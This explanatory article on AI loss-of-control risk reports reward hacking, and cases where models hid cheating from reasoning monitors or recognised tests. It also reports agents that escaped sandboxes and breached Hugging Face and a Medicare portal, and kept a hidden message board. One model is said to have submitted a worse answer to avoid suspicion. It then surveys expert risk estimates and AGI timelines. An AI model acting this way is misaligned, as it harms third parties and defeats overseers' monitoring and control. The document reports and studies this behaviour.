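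Reward-seeking is different from power-seeking. A model is fairly predictable if high scores are its final goal, but if it seeks them only to protect some other goal, it has no reason to keep behaving well once the grader can no longer affect it. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a post about similar experiments, one participant pointed out that nobody can currently tell these two motives apart in a real model.

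### Cheating without mentioning it

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers a chance to catch bad intentions. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models often openly state plans to cheat, in words like "Let's hack", and that a second model can flag them. But when the researchers penalized such thoughts, the model mostly kept cheating and hid its intent.

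Google later saw something similar by accident, when a penalty for cheating reached a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from the safety report on Google's Gemini 4 Argon model, which come from a small training run that was not part of any product. During the run, the share of its cheating that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. Words related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent in its reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent. In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause.

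If those signs track the real amount of cheating, there were 126 cheats at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that the model's reasoning didn't mention rose from 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest.

Training penalized the model for talking about cheating, so it talked about it less, though it still mentioned most of its cheating at the end. This doesn't show that the model was plotting anything. Developers can avoid this mistake by not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning, and Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors. That may not always be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem, even though the researchers had only penalized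 them for drifting too far from their original behavior.

Argon itself did better. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, reported that it did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. This is evidence against the idea that every capable model will already resist oversight when it gets the chance. But the tests measured Argon's behavior rather than its abilities. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google also said it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the ability to undermine or evade human oversight.

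### Models that recognize a test

A good result on a safety test is weaker evidence of safety if the model detects that it is being tested. Mowshowitz quotes Argon reasoning that if it carried out a certain attack, "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". Argon rightly decided against the attack, but the reason it gave would not apply if it predicted that no researcher would see.

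*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that talked more about being in an alignment test as its capabilities training went on, and that often identified such tests correctly. The researchers first assumed it was trying to work out whether the situation was real, but when they read its reasoning, that question did not seem to matter much to it. So they built a simple environment in which hints about reward conflicted with direct instructions, and found that the model increasingly followed the hints as training continued. This artificial setting can't show how often a model would behave worse in real use, but it does suggest that a model may recognize tests as a by-product of looking for whatever earns reward, without any wish to deceive.

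When Højmark and colleagues simply told models what the grader wanted, some treated the information as a trap. One said it would side with users because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, also treated the conflict between the grader's and users' preferences as a test, and wrote code the way users preferred. The researchers used invented training documents partly to avoid this problem, though they worry that more capable models will eventually notice those too.

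At least some AI models often recognize when they are being tested. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main behavioral tests. The rate was highest in some of the situations most relevant to existential risk, such as those about resisting shutdown. Models may also think about grading without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of activity inside another model, Claude Opus 4.8, that found signs of this in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes where the model never mentioned grading.

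Good behavior in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and what models do outside tests deserves extra weight. This doesn't prove that the models would misbehave if they detected no sign of being observed.

### The breach of Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off. It ran the test in an isolated environment that was supposed to give the models no direct internet access. The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and took them from the company's production database.

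Fortune (2026) reports that in May, OpenAI gave models tasks that should have been impossible under the rules of the test environment. The models, working as a group of agents, began leaving one another notes about weaknesses they had found. After an outage on July 4, OpenAI discovered what they were doing, deleted the notes, fixed the weakness and resumed training. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents rebuilt their message board by a different route two days later.

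OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face caught and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on July 19 and connected it to the intrusion the next day.

The agents also got into four accounts on other services and used two of them to relay or store data. OpenAI found no sign of wider damage to those services. It deactivated the most capable model involved, a research prototype that it never meant to release. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

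OpenAI had asked these models to hack, but it is surprising that they attacked a real company that had nothing to do with the test.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

The other breach began with a much more ordinary request. On June 18, 2026, during an internal OpenAI evaluation, an agent researching Australia's public spending on medicine visited a statistics website belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. The site refused some of the agent's requests, and the agent found a way around the blocks. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

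The agent saw non-public files, including internal file names and aggregate health statistics. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent also wrote files to an internal server. Neither OpenAI nor the government found that it had opened any patient's records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". He also said that OpenAI's agents had visited three other Australian sites in an entirely normal way.

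The delay caused much of the anger. OpenAI found the breach on August 11, while reviewing its models for misbehavior, and told the Australian government on September 10 by writing to a public mailbox. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the second part of the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Australia set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime.

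### Misaligned goals, or too much persistence?

On one reading, these agents were simply too persistent. OpenAI called the models in the Hugging Face incident "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who worked on its investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. If people give a model an impossible task, reward it for succeeding and don't make the limits clear, they should expect it to look for a way around those limits. On this reading, better tasks and clearer limits would solve most of the problem.

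In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* (2026), Mowshowitz calls the Hugging Face incident a total failure of alignment training. He argues that a model fails as soon as it tries to break into a target it should know is real, whether or not it succeeds. The lack of malice doesn't rebut this, because the argument for existential risk doesn't depend on malice. A model that treats a security barrier as one more obstacle to finishing its work is a mild example of instrumental convergence.

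The two explanations predict different behavior. If the agents misbehave because they persist at badly specified tasks, the misbehavior should stop when people explain the limits clearly, and the agents should take only what the task requires. If the models have acquired goals that conflict with their developers', they should cross even clear limits, hide what they did, keep any access they gained after the task is over, or resist correction even when they gain nothing by it.

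The evidence so far is mixed. At Hugging Face, the agents appear to have sought test answers and ways to get them, which fits persistence. Unclear limits do little to excuse the Medicare agent, since the site had refused its requests. There are also some signs of concealment. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Even so, the model was trying to get a good result on its task.

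Anthropic's incidents show how much can depend on how a model interprets its situation. After the Hugging Face breach, the company checked its past hacking tests and found 141,006 runs in which the models had open internet access by mistake. In three, Claude broke into real companies' systems. It stopped in one case when it recognized that the target was real, but carried on in the other two, apparently explaining away the evidence. That is a tiny fraction of the runs, though many of them may never have given the model a reason to go outside the test environment.

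ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed both the models and the tests. Anthropic said Claude had shown "motivated reasoning" and recklessness. It also said that people had told Claude there was no internet access when there was, and that one fictional target shared its name with a real website.

Britain's AI Security Institute found a higher rate in its own hacking tests. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8 percent), according to SoftwareSeni, a software company. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of those actions. Because these were also hacking tests, the rate probably doesn't carry over to ordinary office work.

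In August 2026, Anthropic made the most direct attempt to find the cause. It deliberately trained a version of Claude on 80 real training environments in which a model could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model tried to escape its test environment, attack other systems, alter its own reward and evade safety monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models did this to nearly the same degree. Anthropic had reviewed its real training environments that spring and found problems, such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat, in more than 10 percent of them.

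Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) reports that the cheating model was no worse than ordinary Claude on requests unrelated to hacking or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, and it refused to escape to the internet when someone tried to persuade it. But it would do such things when Anthropic told it that the task was graded and put a grader in plain view.

That result partly fits both readings. The model had learned more than a few specific tricks, since it would do terrible things for a grade in situations quite unlike its training, but it had not become generally malicious. In a 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues, by contrast, a model trained to write insecure code began giving dangerous advice on unrelated subjects and named Hitler as its favorite historical figure. The open-model experiments on learned cheating fell in between, with severe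 misalignment in some tests and little in others. How far bad behavior spreads seems to depend heavily on the details of training, which is worrying for anyone who has to predict what the next model will do.

Newer models cheat less, at least in tests. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports results from Gray Swan, an AI security startup that tested models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1 percent of the time, while several other companies' models cheated at least 10 percent of the time. Developers can apparently reduce cheating a great deal, which supports the more optimistic reading. But even at the lower rates, the OpenAI and Anthropic models would cheat about 8 and 41 times in a thousand similar opportunities. Models are also getting better at recognizing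 tests, which could partly explain the low rates.

A better experiment would give one model clear limits and change only whether it believes anyone is grading it. It would also include opportunities to gain access that wouldn't help with the task. If the model took them when it believed nobody was watching, that would be much stronger evidence of a dangerous goal than anything that happened at Hugging Face. If it ignored them across many kinds of work, persistence would be a much more plausible explanation. Researchers would also want to measure what happens inside the model, because it might tailor its words and actions to them.

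### How close is this to losing control?

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control. As miclchen summarizes in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, they added that systems are improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously, and that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations.

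They wrote this before the summer's incidents, which do not overturn it. Hugging Face stopped the agents on its systems, OpenAI switched off the prototype, and nobody has reported an agent that survived on its own afterward. But both breaches happened during OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI noticed nothing suspicious until six days after the Hugging Face compromise ended, while in the Medicare case it took 54 days.

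## How likely and how soon do experts think it is?

Published estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity or permanently disempowers it range from 0.0005 percent to more than 90 percent. They differ partly because people answered different questions about different periods. The rest is real disagreement, which months of argument with money at stake did little to reduce. Estimates of timing have another problem because AI has mostly progressed faster than forecasters expected, and evidence published since the latest large survey suggests that progress has sped up again.

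### The main estimates

The best-known survey of AI researchers is three years old. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, and reported the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Nearly everyone answered at least one question about extinction, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Some readers had suspected that only a handful did, because each person got a random selection of the questions.

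The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate on short-term questions. Rose Hadshar wrote up the AI results with the institute.

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) described it as a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organizations. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The panel considered catastrophic risk for the first time in May and June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In February 2026, the organizers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk polled attendees, 59 of whom allowed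 their answers to be published.

| Date | Who answered | What they estimated | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| 2022 | 29 AI experts | The same | 2100 | Median 3% |
| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2.13% |
| 2022 | 30 AI experts | The same | 2100 | Median 12% |
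| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| September 2025 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% |
| February 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | "Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment", from any cause | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34.1% |
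| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | Median 62% |
| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |

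Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic. He gave his estimate after Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned on September 8, 2026. Coxon wrote that the two companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* also quotes his claim that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon did not say how likely they thought this was.

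Hours later, Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right and gave an estimate of more than 10 percent. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* points out that this was his personal estimate, not Anthropic's. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* quotes him as saying that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger later called the risk from current models low.

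According to Forbes Australia, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", though he didn't give a probability.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) says it is irresponsible to predict that AGI will soon kill everyone, and he thinks such warnings do harm. He doubts that AGI is near, mainly because he doubts that current AI can invent new concepts. He gives no number either.

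### Different disasters, different numbers

The same people answered both questions in the tournament, so their answers show how much the definition matters. Superforecasters thought AI was between five and six times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as to kill nearly everyone, and experts thought it was four times as likely. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would be the worst in history, but more than seven billion people would survive it.

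Experts give much higher probabilities when the threshold for harm is lower. LEAP's experts thought it more likely than not that AI would kill 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* describes a study in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of those risks, the experts saw a more than 10 percent chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years. That category included a financial loss of $100 billion or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, so the word "catastrophic" could easily mislead readers into thinking that these experts were far more worried about extinction than those in the tournament.

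Disempowerment is harder to count than deaths. The tournament's extinction question leaves it out, while the questions to AI researchers and safety leaders include it. One safety leader put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Because they may define disempowerment differently, these two people could expect the same future and give very different answers.

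The safety leaders' question also did not mention AI, so a nuclear war that ended humanity would count. One respondent expected most of the extinction risk to come from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapsed.

Some estimates depend on a condition. In LEAP's slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in its rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The experts' estimate for 2100 is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, and their estimate for 2030 rises from 0.08 percent to 1 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty is conditional on someone building superintelligence, while Carlsmith's 5 percent is unconditional.

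The format of the answer can matter more than any of this. In a survey of the public connected with the tournament, people gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than in percentages. People mostly see percentages used for things like elections and odds for things like lotteries, so each format may suggest a different range of sensible answers. When a reader raised the survey result in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an institute employee replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible, since many experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change their estimates by a factor of a thousand, so it would be worth testing on them directly.

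Quoting only the median can hide a minority who gave much higher estimates. If nine people say 5 percent and one says 90 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 13.5 percent. Similarly, half of the AI researchers said 5 percent or less, but a worried minority pulled the mean up to 16.2 percent.

### Who gets asked

People who think AI is likely to destroy humanity are more likely to work on preventing it, and organizers are more likely to invite them to a summit on existential risk. The safety leaders' median of 25 percent is therefore good evidence of what that community believes, but not of what experts in general believe. Even within this community, answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and nine of the 59 people said 70 percent or more.

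*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a more extreme case. In March 2026, it polled people who had come to a book talk at Harvard to hear Soares discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, roughly ten times that of the AI researchers. Afterward it was between 60 and 80 percent. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the answers further.

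Selection can also work in the other direction because, as Kestin and Soares note, people who choose a career in AI may be inclined to think that it will turn out well. The experts in the 2022 tournament were also an unusual group. About 42 percent of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that gives existential risk high priority, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are probably atypical in any case.

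Superforecasters are worth listening to for a different reason, which is their forecasting record. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2 percent of a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study which found that they could predict events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters could predict events 60 days away. But 300 days is much shorter than the 78 years from the 2022 tournament to 2100, and most of their record is about politics and economics.

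LEAP is probably the best source on what a broad range of experts think, because its organizers recruited prominent people from several fields without requiring an interest in existential risk. Murphy and colleagues found few differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy, so LEAP's results are less likely to depend heavily on the mix of professions. The results could still depend on who agrees to fill in a long survey every month.

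### Months of argument changed few minds

The tournament's organizers hoped that the two groups would learn from each other. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Outcomes as distant as 2100 won't be known in time to pay the winners, so the organizers used reciprocal scoring for those questions. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored higher the closer those predictions were.

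Few people changed their minds, even among the most active. At the end, the experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk, and least about nuclear war.

The format may explain some of the participants' stubbornness. Those who joined the institute's online discussion complained about hastily written notes, comment threads that were too slow for a complicated subject, and feedback that arrived more than a week later, when they had forgotten their reasoning. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so many possible conversations never took place.

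The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers also gave lower estimates of the risk. In the top fifth of each group by this measure, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 percent among superforecasters and 0.24 percent among AI experts. This is weak evidence that better forecasters are less worried, because the top fifth of experts was only five people, and the superforecasters, a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together, had an advantage at predicting one another.

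A later, more intensive project by the Forecasting Research Institute involved 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk. The worried group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

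Such questions are hard to find. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers about 45 nearer-term developments. They seem to disagree more about how a world with very capable AI would turn out than about what AI will do in the next few years. Seeing the same news for a few more years might therefore not change either side's view.

### Ten percent in ten years as a yearly risk

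Insurers work with annual hazards, and converting the estimates to that form makes different horizons easier to compare. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is the same number, h, in every year that humanity gets through. The chance of getting through n years is then (1 − h) multiplied by itself n times. If P is the chance of catastrophe over the whole period, the annual hazard is

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

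Hubinger's figure of 10 percent over ten years is equivalent to a constant risk of about 1.05 percent a year (1 − 0.9^(1/10)). That is almost exactly the fire risk of the houses in the earlier example, but an existential catastrophe would affect everyone at once.

The same 10 percent spread over the 74 years to 2100, as in LEAP's rapid scenario, comes to about 0.14 percent a year. The safety leaders' median of 25 percent by 2100 comes to about 0.39 percent a year. That risk for a single year is slightly higher than the superforecasters' estimate for extinction from AI over the entire period to 2100, which was 0.38 percent. Their estimate comes to about one in 20,000 a year. The AI researchers' 5 percent can't be converted to a yearly rate because Grace and colleagues set no deadline in that question.

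The formula assumes a constant rate, which nobody in this debate seems to believe. Hubinger considers the risk from current models low, so he presumably expects most of the danger toward the end of his ten years. If the risk were zero for the first five years, a constant rate over the next five would have to be about 2.1 percent a year to reach the same total. Over a longer period, a constant 1.05 percent a year would put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at about 54 percent, although Hubinger's statement gives no reason to think he believes that. The rate could fall to almost nothing if people solve alignment, or a century's worth of risk could be concentrated in a few months if they build superintelligence without solving it.

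### When do they expect AGI?

The Forecasting Research Institute published LEAP's main forecast for AGI in June 2026, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, using answers the panel gave in April and May. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labor.

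The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was slightly earlier, 2047.

The experts' dates for AGI, including 2050, apply only if it arrives this century, which they consider 80 percent likely. Multiplying the two gives about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the odds become even somewhere in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because the medians come from different people's answers. The forecast is also about when most of a panel will agree that a system is AGI, and experts could keep arguing about that for years after it starts doing most people's jobs.

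The safety leaders expected AGI much sooner. Their median dates were 2030 for a 25 percent chance and 2033 for a 50 percent chance. Their definition was stricter in one respect, because it required machines that could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, including physical work such as construction and cutting hair. One respondent would have given dates one to three years earlier if only computer work had counted. If both groups had used the same definition, their estimates would probably have been even further apart.

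A forecast of the risk of extinction by a given year depends partly on when the forecaster expects AGI to arrive. Someone who expects AGI in 2057 will see little risk from it before 2040, however dangerous they think it will be.

### Faster progress since late 2025

Several measurements suggest that AI progress sped up around the start of 2026, and much of this evidence appeared after LEAP's panel answered.

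In November 2026, OpenAI published data on its models' pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, calculated from this data that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The standard rules of thumb for how loss falls as models grow would suggest a slowdown.

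These figures come from one company and measure how well models predict that company's own code. A model that predicts code better is usually better at other things too, but nobody knows how to convert a fall in loss into a date for AGI. Still, the result contradicts the idea that pretraining had stopped producing large gains.

The other new measurement, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), tests how well models do AI research. It gave 20 models eight open-ended research problems and measured how well they designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results. Each model was compared with the best attempt by 24 human experts. A model that matches the expert's score with half as much computing for experiments has an "experimental taste" of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3.

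From 2023 to December 2025, the best models' score on this measure doubled about every 14 months, which is 1.8-fold growth a year. Since then it has doubled about every three months, which is 16-fold growth a year. The recent estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent range from 1.7 to 5.0 months, but even doubling every five months would mean about fivefold growth a year.

The result matters for the timing of AGI because computing power limits how many experiments AI companies can run. If AI gets more out of each experiment, research speeds up, which may produce AI that is better at research. That is a modest version of the intelligence explosion Good described in 1965. But Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models fixed problems and did not test whether they could choose good ones, which may be the harder part of research. Companies would also have to wait for large training runs to finish.

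A third measurement is METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's estimate of the horizon's doubling time fell from about seven months to about three and a half when it concentrated on recent models, which means growth of about tenfold a year instead of about threefold.

In spring 2026, the median expert on LEAP's panel expected the longest task that a model could complete 80 percent of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The median expert gave even odds that the figure would reach eight hours by 2030. At METR's earlier, slower estimate of the growth rate, the figure would reach that length in early 2027.

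Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked at four measures and found that one showed no speedup, with a straight line fitting it best. That measure gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is not how companies have recently been training them. The faster gains may therefore be concentrated in the kinds of work that companies train for. This is only partly reassuring, since that work includes AI research and long software tasks.

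Taken together, the new evidence makes LEAP's median of 2050 look too late. It is unclear by how much, because the last few obstacles to doing every office job well may be unlike anything these tests measure.

### How accurate have the forecasts been?

Forecasters have usually underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the 2022 tournament with what had happened by 2025. These are the probabilities the two groups had given to the results that AI went on to achieve:

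| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, questions from many school and university subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes forecasting contests from 2021 to 2023 in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt saw machine learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimate progress at first. By the second year the researchers had adjusted, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

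In August and September 2025, LEAP's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median expert's estimates as 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040.

About a year later, on September 8, 2026, the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution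 of prime numbers. The proof was found with the company's model Claude, and a computer has checked every step.

The event happened, as the panel had forecast with 60 percent probability, but sooner than the panel expected. The median expert gave it a 10 percent chance of happening by 2027, and it happened more than a year before that deadline. One such miss is compatible with good forecasting, but the same forecasters should not miss this way repeatedly.

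Some of the low forecasts are excusable because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and many of the lower forecasters thought this made the early dates almost impossible whatever AI could do. Others underestimated AI's mathematical ability. Some argued that AI would need an entirely new architecture, and one expert wrote that current AI did not seem able to do this sort of creative work "at all". Many of the higher forecasters had trusted the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems within a year and a half. He was nearly right about the date, although another company solved one first.

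A quarter of the experts had put the chance of this happening by 2030 at 50 percent or more, and another quarter at 10 percent or less. Now that it has happened, someone who had equally trusted an expert who said 50 percent and one who said 10 percent should trust the first about five times as much on questions about AI and mathematics.

People who expect fast progress also make mistakes. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in a contest on AI progress in 2025 was about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. Participants in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about green technology, expecting machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they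 did. So forecasters do not underestimate every technology, and those who know the recent trends can predict AI fairly well one year ahead.

On the 38 tournament questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasts from both groups were no more accurate than those of a simple program that extended the existing trend.

### Do these misses make extinction more likely?

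Errors in past AI forecasts weaken estimates of extinction risk, but less than one might expect. The errors are mostly about when very capable AI will arrive, while an extinction forecast also depends on what happens after it does.

After the 2022 tournament, its organizers asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 percent to 6 percent. The second question covered extinction from any cause, so the true increases are probably somewhat smaller. A superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 would therefore have reason to raise their estimate about fourfold, which would still leave it below the experts' original median. Differences over timing explain only a small part of the gap between the groups, since the experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters'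 without the assumption and six times with it.

LEAP's experts put the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10 percent in the rapid-progress scenario and 2 percent in the slow one. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress adds risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Evidence of faster progress makes the rapid scenario more likely, so an expert who thought the slow scenario likely in spring 2026 and has followed the news since should probably be more worried now.

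We can learn much less from the missed forecasts about what capable AI will do. The fictional AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which could also solve the Riemann hypothesis, went on to start a pandemic, while the real one helped a mathematician write a proof. This shows that a forecaster can be badly wrong about AI's abilities without being wrong about its danger, but it is not very reassuring, since the real system may be weaker than the fictional one in other ways.

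A good record on near-term questions can't settle whom to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 near-term questions and their views on long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

Waiting to see which forecast is right doesn't help much either. Humanity would survive any given year about 99 times out of 100 if Hubinger's 1.05 percent a year were correct, and almost every time if the superforecasters' one in 20,000 were. Another year of survival would therefore barely favor either estimate, and if humanity did go extinct, nobody would be left to update the forecasters' scores.

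Smaller disasters can provide a test much sooner. LEAP's experts gave a 62 percent chance that AI will kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050. If it does, they thought there is a one in four chance that it happens by 2031 and an even chance that it happens by 2035. Together, these estimates imply roughly a 15 percent chance of such an event by 2031 and 31 percent by 2035. The experts most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

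## Why do some people reject the argument?

Many people who reject the argument for existential risk still expect AI to change the world enormously. Amadori and colleagues group a lot of them under the "replacement doctrine", which holds that AI will take over much of the work people do, and may concentrate wealth or spread manipulation, but won't end civilization. Other critics object less to the argument than to the attention it gets, which they think helps AI companies and hurts the people AI already harms.

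### Would an AI system want power?

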